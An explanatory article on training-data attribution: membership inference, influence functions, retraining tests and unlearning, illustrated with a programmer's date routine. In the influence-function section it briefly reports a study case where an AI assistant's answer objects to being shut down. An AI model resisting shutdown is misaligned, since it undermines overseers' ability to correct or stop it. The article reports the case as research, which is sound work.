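When nobody outside the company can search the data, the remaining evidence is in the model's probabilities. Training on a document raises the probability that the model gives to its tokens, so a document the model has seen should look slightly less surprising than one it hasn't. Tests built on this are called membership inference. The raw probability isn't enough, because the text of a common licence is predictable to any model and a list of random passwords to none. A better test compares the suspect model with a reference model that never saw the document:

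score = average over the document's tokens of [log p(token | suspect model) − log p(token | reference model)]

If the model being tested gives a token a probability of 61% and the reference model gives it 60%, the token adds log(0.61/0.60), or about 0.017, to the document's score. The tester flags documents that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the training documents but also flags more documents that weren't in the training data.

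Researchers have struggled to establish how well this works. Many compared older documents with ones published after the model's training ended, but these groups differ in topic and style as well as in whether they were in the training data. Classifiers that never used the model told the groups apart better than the published tests did. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues removed this problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026) by choosing which documents the model was trained on.

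The team, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion weights. The Allen Institute had published its own run of that stage, and a fixed random seed let the team use the same text in the same order, except for 0.2% of the chunks, which it replaced with its own documents. The institute's run, the "twin", therefore produced nearly the same model without those documents.

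The inserted documents came from 7,814 pairs, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar length and were similarly difficult for the model before the experiment. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document went into training and which stayed out. Because the choice was random, any systematic difference between the two groups afterwards must come from the training.

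The main results use 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. A single exposure raised the probability of a document's tokens by about 2% relative to its partner's, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of the pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that it rarely identified a particular one. With the twin as reference, the AUC was 0.767. This is the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of the outside documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the training documents.

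Even that figure overstates the test's usefulness when training documents are rare. If an investigator screened 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, the test would find about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Adjusting each document's score for its own random variation raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%, and also setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised it to 31.4%. Short Stack Exchange posts were much easier to detect than long arXiv papers.

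The quality of the reference model mattered a great deal, and no outsider would have access to the twin model. The third column of the table uses the unadjusted score, with a separate threshold for each type of text.

| Reference available to the tester | AUC | Training documents caught at 1% false alarms | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of several methods) | 0.566 | – | – |
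| The model's published state before this stage | 0.603 | 2.8% | 87 |
| A rerun of the recipe with the data in another order | 0.745 | 8.2% | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 16.5% | 13 |

The last column covers the easier task of determining whether the developer trained on a whole collection. Variation between documents averages out as their number grows, so even a small, consistent difference becomes detectable. With the twin, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting a collection that was in the training data, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

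This test works only if the comparison documents are comparable to the documents being tested. Because the team had inserted so many arXiv papers into the training data, the model also became better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen, and this improvement was larger than the effect of including a given paper. When the team compared 13 papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which were in the training data, the test wrongly classified the papers as training documents more than 99.9% of the time.

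Repetition made detection much easier. Among arXiv papers, the share detected at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 6% for one exposure to 41% for four and 79% for eight, though these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Later training in the same stage weakened the effect, and documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of the stage. Post-training, meaning fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, weakened it much less. After the team put both models through the institute's full recipe, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697. A developer can't count on post-training to remove the evidence, but it does make single documents harder to detect.

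### One author with one repository

The programmer who wrote the date routine is in nearly the worst position to use such a test, because a single file that the model saw once will usually go undetected, and a positive result may well be a false alarm. If the repository was public for years and the model's developer is known to train on GitHub, those facts are already better evidence that the file was in the training data than the test score would be.

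A larger repository might count as a collection. The author could compare, say, twenty public files with twenty similar files that were kept private. Banaei and colleagues didn't test code, however, and files from one project share names and habits, so they provide less independent evidence than twenty unrelated documents. Forks help if they survived the removal of duplicates, because the model will then have seen the text many times. But they also make the result less useful for a claim of credit, because the score can't show whether the model saw the author's file or a copy with the author's name removed.

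Both versions of the test require the model's probability for every token and a reference model close to the suspect one. Someone suing the maker of a closed commercial model may get these through a court, but an ordinary user generally can't. Without a reference model, the tests did little better than guessing. *Trained Without My Consent* (2024) attempts a test for code that does not need the training data, using a classifier trained on identifiers unique to each program. Anyone can try a simpler test by giving the model the lines before a misspelt comment or an arbitrary constant and seeing whether it supplies the rest. Models can complete predictable text that they never saw, so a correct ending to a common phrase does not show that the model trained on it. If the model repeatedly produces the exact misspelling, that is good evidence that it trained on the file or a copy of it. Failure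 to produce the misspelling is weak evidence that it did not. A law that required developers to disclose their training data file by file would settle the question.

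## Estimating how much a source influenced an output

Measuring how much the date routine's repository contributed to an answer takes more than finding it in the training data or matching its text to the answer. Retraining the model without the repository would measure its contribution, but no developer could afford a separate training run for every document someone asks about. An influence estimate instead uses the finished weights and the training documents to approximate what retraining would show.

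### The influence function

Most estimates build on the influence function, which statisticians devised in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017. It uses the gradient of a text, which is also used in training. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the text's loss changes as that weight increases. The output's gradient is written g_out and the document's is g_doc. The calculation also needs the Hessian, H, a table with a row and a column for every weight. Its entries give how fast the average training gradient changes as each weight changes, which describes how sharply the training loss curves.

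Suppose training has reached the point where the average loss over all N documents is lowest. The average gradient there is zero. Now let one document count slightly more than the others, by a small amount ε. The lowest point moves by a small step Δ, and after that step the average gradient is HΔ instead of zero. At the new lowest point, this must cancel the document's extra pull:

HΔ + ε g_doc = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_doc

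Multiplying the step by the output's gradient, weight by weight, and adding up the products gives the effect on the output:

change in the output's loss ≈ ε × (−g_out · H⁻¹ g_doc)

The part in brackets is the document's influence. A negative value means the document lowers the output's loss and so makes the output more likely. Adding a second copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N. Deleting it corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the change in loss has the opposite sign. Some papers, including *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), define the score by deletion and drop the minus sign.

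A hypothetical model has two weights and 1,000 training documents. Its Hessian has 4 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the diagonal of its inverse is 0.25 and 2. The output is the date routine, with gradient (2, 1).

| Document | Gradient | H⁻¹ × gradient | Influence | Change in the output's loss from a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python tutorial | (3, 0) | (0.75, 0) | −1.5 | −0.0015 |
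| Author's repository | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | −4 | −0.004 |

A second copy of the repository would raise the routine's probability by about 0.4%, and a second copy of the tutorial by about 0.15%. Without the Hessian the ranking reverses, because the products of the gradients are 6 for the tutorial and 2 for the repository. The tutorial pulls harder, but on a weight that the other documents hold in place (curvature 4). The repository moves its weight further because little else depends on that weight (curvature 0.5).

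A real model's Hessian is too large for any computer to store, let alone invert. Olmo 3's 32 billion weights would give it about 10²¹ entries. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so H may have no inverse.

In work at Anthropic, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) dealt with both problems in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They replaced H with a related table that cannot have negative curvature and added a small constant to its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. They then approximated the table with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and describes each layer with two small tables, one for the signals entering it and one for how the loss responds to the signals leaving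 it. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables together have two million.

The result estimates how the finished model would change if it learned a little more from one document while its weights and other predictions stayed close to where they are. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this quantity, which is narrower than what retraining would measure, and not against retraining.

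### Facts and procedures

With these shortcuts, Grosse and colleagues could study models of up to 52 billion weights, far larger than in earlier work. For most outputs, they scored at least ten million training passages. In their 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. But no single passage explained an output. In the eight cases they plotted, no passage reached a score of 1, at which adding another copy of it to the training data would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7.

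For larger models, the most influential passages also matched the output less literally. In one test, an AI assistant's answer objected to being shut down. The passages that most influenced the smallest model only shared phrases with that answer, while the top passage for the largest model was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues computed the influence scores on pretrained models, although the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant.

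In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare recalling facts with reasoning. For two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they scored how much each of five million pretraining documents influenced the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones per model. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though many of the intermediate answers appeared elsewhere in the five million documents.

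The documents that influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or mathematics for computing a slope. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others, even when the numbers differed. Individual documents had less influence on reasoning than on recall. In the larger model, though, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, a difference that Ruis and colleagues warn may be noise. They scored only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data, so they could have missed rare but highly influential documents.

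Later work has complicated the finding about facts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. They examined facts that only the first model had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France. Among the ten sentences with the highest influence estimates for each fact, 19% on average mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. Some of the influence attributed to these partial matches is probably real, since frequent mentions of Paris make "Paris" a likelier answer to any question about capitals. Some of it comes from the method, which favoured very short fragments such as a city name and a date.

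The finding about procedures has held up better, though with a qualification about which documents count. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with four kinds of invented arithmetic text: worked examples, single sums, procedures described in words, and code that performs the steps. The models saw problems that multiply and then add during training, and were tested on 200 problems that add and then multiply. The team then took a model that was just beginning to solve the test problems and continued training it in separate runs, each with one kind of text deleted.

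| Text deleted | Test problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random text, same amount | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |

The model needed demonstrations of the procedure and hardly used descriptions of it. But the worked examples had the same format as the test, which must account for part of their effect. Earlier training also mattered. After a short phase of arithmetic training, a model pretrained on code solved 130 of the problems, compared with 26 for a model pretrained on web text. An estimate limited to the arithmetic phase would miss the code's contribution.

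### Newer methods and text search

Searching for similar text takes much less computation than calculating gradients, so an influence estimate is worth computing only if it does better than a search. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, compared the two. Its method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores them for reuse, about 24 trillion numbers for 365 million passages. BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, was better at finding passages that stated a fact. TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model's answer when the model trained on them for one more step. The gap between the two narrowed as the models grew.

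In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues at ETH Zurich reversed the calculation. The influence formula gives the same value if the document and the output swap places, so a document that strongly affects an output should also be strongly affected by it. Their method, DABGO, trains one copy of the finished model for ten steps to make the output more likely and another for ten steps to make it less likely. It then computes the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the size of the difference.

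The team tested DABGO on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia summaries and the other on old books from Project Gutenberg. They trained each model for one more step on the highest-ranked passages and measured the percentage change in the output's probability. Gecko, in the table, is a text search that compares meaning instead of words.

| Passages used | Random | BM25 | Gecko | TrackStar | DABGO |
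|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, top 1 | 1.6 | 159.1 | 43.5 | 3.9 | 133.8 |
| Wikipedia, top 10 | 8.8 | 57.0 | 29.9 | 8.9 | 77.7 |
| Gutenberg, top 1 | 42.9 | 75.7 | 127.5 | 61.7 | 98.3 |
| Gutenberg, top 20 | 42.8 | 104.4 | 258.5 | 60.6 | 470.7 |

Text search found the best single passage in both collections, while DABGO found the better long list. This suggests that a search is a sensible first step for an author with one suspected source, and that DABGO is more useful when an output's style comes from many passages. The percentages count changes in either direction, so a passage that made the output less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. They therefore suit a study of sensitivity better than a claim for credit. Berdoz and colleagues also deleted the top passages and retrained, and deleting DABGO's choices did the most damage, but they tested only four outputs.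 Each output requires two passes over the whole training set, which for Olmo 3 would mean reading 11 trillion tokens.

Text search is most likely to pick the wrong source when many documents resemble the answer but only one contains it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test for this at Microsoft. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then further trained nine open-weight models on them. For each article they also made an "anti-document" with the same subject and style and much of the same wording, but with the key facts removed or changed. They then asked the nine models about the articles and had various tools pick the source of each answer.

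The study's best tool is a small neural network that learns to match answers to documents, using the model's internal signals as well as the text. It ranked a true source in its top ten for 52.2% of the answers, compared with 37.3% for the strongest of eleven text-search methods, chosen separately for each model and style of question. The figures were 77.2% and 55.7% for plainly worded questions, but only 17.7% and 12.0% for indirect questions, which share few words with the source.

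These scores don't estimate influence as the formula defines it. The tool learns from answers whose sources are already known, and a real training set doesn't include that information. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank isn't proof that a document caused an answer. The test counts a paraphrase of the right article as a correct source, so in the date example, a tool could pass by naming one of the forty forks instead of the author's repository.

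### Can an estimate support a claim for credit?

Researchers usually check these estimates by retraining models far smaller than commercial ones, so it is unclear how well the estimates hold at commercial scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studied how models learn grammar from 100 million tokens or fewer, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours for its check, and Olmo 3 trained on about 55,000 times as much text. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effect of changing the data. However, when Ruis and colleagues removed documents from a 7-billion-weight model's fine-tuning data according to their estimated influence, the model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents. This supports using the estimates to choose which documents to test properly, but not treating the scores as measurements.

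Estimates are also unstable over the course of training. Lee and colleagues used a method that follows every update, not just the finished model, and compared its predictions with actual retraining on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Over stretches of 100 steps, predictions for their larger model scored between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, predictions for the smaller model scored only 0.17 and 0.22. Rankings of individual passages didn't carry over to a second run with a different random seed, although the pattern for each kind of text did. This may not matter to an author whose complaint is about one particular model, but a score from one run is weak evidence about counterfactual dependence, which averages over many runs.

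Developers can also change the scores by altering a model after pretraining. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 books and supposed that payment was owed for 15 of them, according to two gradient-based methods, TRAK and LoGra. They then trained the model further on those 15 books and made it partly forget the other five. The share owed for the 15 books fell from 72 cents in the dollar to 26 under TRAK and to 60 under LoGra, even though a judge (another language model) found their authors' style easier to recognise in the output. This is probably because a well-learned text has a small gradient, so learning a book better lowers its score. Dividing each gradient by its overall size, as TrackStar does, should reduce this effect, but Sindlinger and colleagues blame the same correction for the short fragments in their results.

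These calculations need both the model's weights and its training documents, so an outside author can't run any of them on a closed model. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that researchers can trace knowledge to its sources only when developers disclose both. A developer could give an independent examiner access, but the choice of method would still matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. Naming the method before anyone sees the results would make this harder.

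Even an accurate estimate may not identify anyone in particular to credit. If thousands of programs each had a small influence on a date routine, listing them doesn't help the programmer or the authors. Copies add to the problem. Identical files have identical gradients, so the formula gives the original file and an exact copy in a fork the same score.

One reply is to add up influence by person instead of by document. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes this for music, where a creator's whole catalogue would earn a payment even if no single song stood out. But it calculates that current estimates for audio are so noisy that nearly all creators would do better with a fixed fee. For creative writing, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) sketches a general acknowledgement for everyone whose work is in the training data, with individual credit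 only when an output closely resembles a rare element of someone's text. Applied to code, this would credit the author of the date routine when the model repeats the misspelt comment, but not when it only checks a date's format before converting it.

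## Retraining a model without the disputed data

In the retraining test, the developer trains the model again without the disputed work and counts how often the new model still produces the output. Influence estimates only approximate this test. The result depends on choices the developer makes before training, and it is easy to misread.

### Designing the test

The experimenter first has to decide which outputs to count. For the date routine, "the same thirty lines" is too narrow because even the original model's wording varies between requests, and "code that converts dates correctly" is too broad because nearly any model trained on code can write some. "Code that reads two-digit years below 43 as 20xx" identifies the author's odd rule without requiring identical wording. Similarly, a retrained model may still prove the theorem without the disputed lemma, so correct proofs and correct proofs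 that use the lemma need separate counts. The experimenter should settle these descriptions before reading any answers, because it is easy to find one afterwards that gives the preferred result.

The experimenter next has to choose what to remove. In the invented example, that choice made the difference between a 2-point and a 55-point drop. If resources allow, the experimenter should try several removals, from the single file up to the whole method. A wide removal also needs a control, a model trained with the same amount of code removed at random. If the control also gets worse at dates, part of the drop comes from having less code to learn from.

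The models trained with and without the disputed data each need several training runs, because results vary between runs of the same recipe. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) repeated one training recipe three times in each of five families of small models. In the median family, the loss on one fact in ten differed between runs by 0.93 or more, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. The number of runs also limits how strong the evidence can be. With three runs on each side, all the retrained models would rank below all the original ones by chance one time in 20, and with two runs on each side, one time in six.

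Finally, the experimenter has to sample each model many times. Suppose the original model proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts, and the retrained model fails 50 times in a row. This is only weak evidence that the original model's success depended on the removed data, because the original model would also fail 50 times in a row 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

| Original model's success rate | Chance that it fails 50 times in a row | Failures in a row needed to bring that chance below 5% |
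|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 14 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Detecting a partial drop in the success rate takes more attempts than detecting a drop to zero. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 0.5% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 860 attempts from each model. Outsiders often don't know the original rate, because developers announce the proof that worked and may not mention failed attempts. The test therefore has to start with fresh attempts by the original model. These will often succeed less frequently than the announcement suggests, because people dispute an output only after a model has produced it.

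### Reading the result

| Retrained models, compared with the original | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the output as often | The removed material was not necessary | Whether the original model learned the output from it |
| Produce it less often | The removed material made the output more likely | Whether one particular answer owed anything to it |
| Never produce it, over enough attempts | The output depended on the removed material | Whether the model copied the material or built on it |
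| Solve the problem another way | The form of the answer depended on the removed material | Whether the solution itself did |

Even if a model retrained without the author's file still produces the routine, the original model may have learned it mostly from that file. This is possible if the forks and the repository were each enough for a model to learn the routine from. The developer has shown only that a model can learn the routine without the file.

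People can just as easily read too much into the retrained model's failure to produce an output, since a proof can depend on a paper's lemma without copying the paper. To show copying, the author needs to point to an arbitrary detail that disappears when the source is removed, such as the misspelt comment.

### What happened when researchers retrained models

Liu and colleagues show that the answer depends heavily on what counts as removing a passage. They retrained a model after applying the strict filter described earlier, which deleted any text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, and it still finished about 1% of the passages. When they deleted only exact copies, it finished about 40%.

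Deleting exact matches had left near-duplicates in the training data. One passage the model could still complete was the sentence from the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". Deleting that wording left the many ordinary copies of the sentence in place. Other passages were predictable without any particular source, such as a price list in which each line adds a dollar to the discount. As the filter became stricter, a model trained on a separate portion of the web could also complete a growing share of the remaining passages, so completing them did not require memory of the deleted text. A developer who deletes the author's date routine but leaves its forks in the training data has therefore shown very little by reporting that the model still writes the routine.

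Facts are harder to remove than passages, because a text can convey a fact without stating it in any one sentence. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) used several methods to remove 500 facts from Persian text, including the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. They then took a model with 572 million weights, already trained on English, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of the Persian text. They tested the model in Persian, with five plausible answers to each question, so guessing would score 20%.

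| Persian training text | Share of the text removed | Facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences that mention none of the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences that name both Einstein and Princeton (and so on) | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names Einstein (and so on) | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| None (English training only) | – | 26.0% |

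Deleting the sentences that stated a fact outright lowered the score by less than 7 points. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the connection across sentence boundaries, for example from a paragraph that names Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. To bring the score close to the floor, they had to delete every sentence that named the subject, about 14 times as much text. The control, which removed text at random, left the score unchanged, so the drop came from the missing facts and not from the smaller amount of text.

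Some of the remaining score came from English. Even when no Persian sentence named the subject, the model gave the right Persian answer for 40% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24% of the facts it got wrong in English. A developer who deletes a German paper to test a claim of credit may therefore also have to look for English accounts of it. Finding the data to delete would also be harder in most disputes than in this experiment, because Oji and colleagues could search for a name, while a programming trick or a step in a proof often has none.

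Both experiments removed many things at once. An individual author's case more often involves a single document, and Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested that case by adding one passage instead of removing one. They trained 32 models of 124 million weights from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens, using eight random seeds and four versions per seed. In three versions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in a single batch early in training. Depending on the version, the new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth version, the twin, was left unchanged. The four versions of each seed were bitwise identical until that batch, so every later difference between them came from that one row.

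Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two prose passages gave its tokens about 4% more probability than models that had seen the other passage. This held for both passages in all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. For the passage about the invented person, this is good evidence that the effect had faded, because they would still have detected an effect of the original size. The evidence is weaker for the other passage, which had originally produced a difference of only 0.044 in loss. The smallest difference they could reliably detect at the end was 0.079, so the whole effect could have remained undetected.

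The inserted row still changed the finished model's weights. The distance between a model with an inserted row and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. But this distance was nearly the same for all three kinds of text, including random characters, so it can't be used to tell what the row contained. Anyone who used it to measure a document's influence would get a large number for any document, even though the researchers found little difference in behaviour between the models and their twins on the measures they used.

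Comparing models only with the twin would also have misled the researchers, because one of the largest differences from the twin at the end of training was on a passage that the models had never seen. The researchers avoided this error by comparing models that had seen one passage with models that had seen the other.

The experiment tested only one passage length, one small model and one point in training. Still, its result agrees with that of Banaei and colleagues, who found that documents inserted early in the training of a model about eight times as large kept at most a fifth of their initial effect. An author whose file was used in training once, near the start, should expect a retraining test to find no effect. The test may find a clear effect for a file with forty forks, but only if the experimenter removes the forks too.

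### Obstacles to testing a commercial model

Forks with the author's name are easy to find, but forum threads and rewritten versions are harder. Every copy the experimenter misses makes the source look less necessary than it was.

A more basic problem is that later papers reuse earlier results. Suppose a paper from 2015 introduced a lemma that 300 later papers use. Deleting only the 2015 paper leaves the lemma in the other 300. Deleting all 301 also removes everything else they contributed, so if the retrained model then fails to prove the theorem, nobody can say which paper it needed. Neither deletion measures how much the result depended on the 2015 paper alone.

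Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples. If QwQ-32B had learned the date routine from the author's repository, its answers could pass the routine on to an Olmo model that was never trained on the repository. A clean test would also require a new QwQ-32B trained without the repository, which the Olmo team cannot produce.

Each of Speck and Shepard's runs took 9.8 hours, but retraining a large model would take far longer. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model takes about 570,000 times as much computation as one of their runs. On the same hardware, it would last more than 600 years. Training five seeds with the disputed work and five without it would take ten such runs, plus any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large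 Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, considered retraining models without particular algorithms and rejected the idea because of its cost.

For a closed model, an outsider would also have to trust the company's account of what it removed. The author and the developer could at least agree in advance on the output, the data to remove and the number of attempts, much as Speck and Shepard chose their main comparison before they had results.

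### Smaller models

Training two small models on the same data, except that only one gets the disputed work, is a test that takes less compute. It can work when a small model can produce the output. If neither model ever solves the problem, the comparison is uninformative. That is the likely result for a proof that only the strongest models can find.

Even when the small model succeeds, it may depend on the source more or less than the large model does. Small models memorise less. Liu and colleagues' smallest model could finish 76,648 passages of web text, and their largest, with 2.8 billion weights, could finish 175,813 from the same text. The test can therefore understate the dependence, because a file that a large model can reproduce may have little effect on a small one. Small models are also worse at reasoning, so the test can overstate the dependence when a small model needs to see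 a lemma that a larger one could derive. This makes the test more informative about distinctive code, where a positive result probably holds for larger models too, than about a mathematical result that a stronger model might reach without the source.

### Models trained only on older text

Another way to ensure that a model never saw a source is to train it only on text written before the source existed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose such rediscoveries as a general test of whether AI can produce transformative science. The experiment also bears on provenance, because a model that rediscovers an idea using only earlier text did not need later accounts of it.

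Several groups have now built such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a modern twin of the same design, trained on web text. They also gave a series of old-text models a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains code, and their correct programs were all either single lines or small changes to an example. In the best-known case, the example shifted each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that undoes this by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This answer combined copying from the prompt with one small, correct inference.

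Similar attempts in physics have done no better so far. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum theory or relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly produced plausible period prose without the physics.

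These failures don't show that the later sources were necessary, because the old-text models may fail at physics simply because they are weak. They are small, and their training text is poor because all of it comes from scanned paper. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, and about 70% as efficiently after some automatic cleaning. The right comparison is the modern twin, which is the same size but was trained on the later text. If it also failed when given the same hints, the missing text would not explain the result.

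A success would need checking too, because later text gets into the training data. Old books carry modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries record wrong dates. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but the finished model could give details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. They avoided modern text-recognition software, which would have read the scans more accurately, because it inserted modern facts into the old pages. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff points to a leak, but the test can miss leaks about earlier events, since the model may have learned the correct answer from a modern account.

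According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a current model to answer as if it were 1930, instead of training a new one, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through its consequences.

Recent disputes can be tested without training a new model, because older models with known cutoffs already exist. Suppose an author published a method in March 2025. If a model whose data ends in December 2024 also finds the method with web search turned off, the publication was not needed to find it, though the author's earlier drafts or talks might still have been in the data. If the older model fails, that is only weak evidence for the author's claim, since the newer model is usually also larger and better trained, and its data includes other work published in the meantime.

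### Unlearning

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It takes far less computation than retraining, and anyone can try it on a model with downloadable weights, even without the training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models could reinvent 20 well-known algorithms after being trained not to reveal them. They took three models of 4 to 12 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to reward readable answers that contained no information about a given algorithm. Afterwards, 90% to 96% of answers to probing questions revealed nothing about it, depending on the model. The researchers then gave the model a programming task that required the algorithm's speed, let it run and revise its code, and repeated this 128 times per algorithm.

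For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models succeeded without hints, although two of them had solved almost all the tasks before unlearning. Every model recovered Kadane's algorithm, a short method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in more than 80% of attempts, but none recovered Strassen's faster way of multiplying matrices without hints. With step-by-step hints, two of the models wrote working versions of Strassen's method, so they had kept the skill to program it. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, so a few of the 9 might have appeared in a longer experiment.

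Zhao and colleagues treat these recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what a model without the knowledge could do, because unlearning leaves some knowledge behind. That limit holds only if unlearning does no other harm to the model. The largest model scored 82% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition before unlearning, 53% after unlearning the Hungarian algorithm (a method for matching workers to jobs), and 46% after unlearning another algorithm. It recovered neither algorithm. General damage may explain some of its failures but not all of them, since one of the smaller models lost only about four points on average and failed on the same two algorithms.

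This kind of unlearning also removes a method regardless of who described it. In the date example, it corresponds to removing every program that uses the method, which had a 55-point effect. It cannot show how much one author's repository contributed to the model.

Yang and Yeung examined whether unlearning resembles retraining. They taught nine small models two sets of invented facts, then used several methods to make them forget the first set. For comparison, they trained reference models on the second set alone. Some methods train the model on specific questions, either to make the right answers less likely or to restore the answers it gave before it learned the facts. Between 77% and 87% of the models altered in this way retained the facts when the researchers rephrased the questions. Methods that edit the weights more directly made the models forget across different phrasings, but also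 damaged their knowledge of the facts they were supposed to keep.

The usual check compares the altered model with a retrained one on the same phrasings that the unlearning used, so it missed knowledge that other phrasings could still bring out. When the researchers rephrased the questions, models that had passed the check gave the supposedly forgotten facts about 17 times as much probability as a model that had never learned them. A developer could pass the check honestly and still have a model that uses the disputed source when a user words the request differently.

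Complete ignorance of the removed data would also be the wrong goal. Yang and Yeung also used TOFU, a standard set of made-up questions and answers for testing unlearning. A model retrained without a tenth of it still had a loss of only 0.5 to 2 on the missing part, compared with about 8 on unrelated new questions, because it had learned from the other nine tenths what such answers look like. If a model can reconstruct the date routine from the rest of the training data, an unlearned model that can't write it has forgotten too much.

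Someone acting in bad faith could simply suppress the answers without removing the knowledge. Yang and Yeung did this by adding a fixed penalty that made the supposedly forgotten answers less likely to appear. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every check based on its outputs. Briefly retraining the model on the facts would expose the trick, because it would relearn them almost at once, but this test requires access to the weights.

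## Recalled or constructed: mathematical results disputed in 2026

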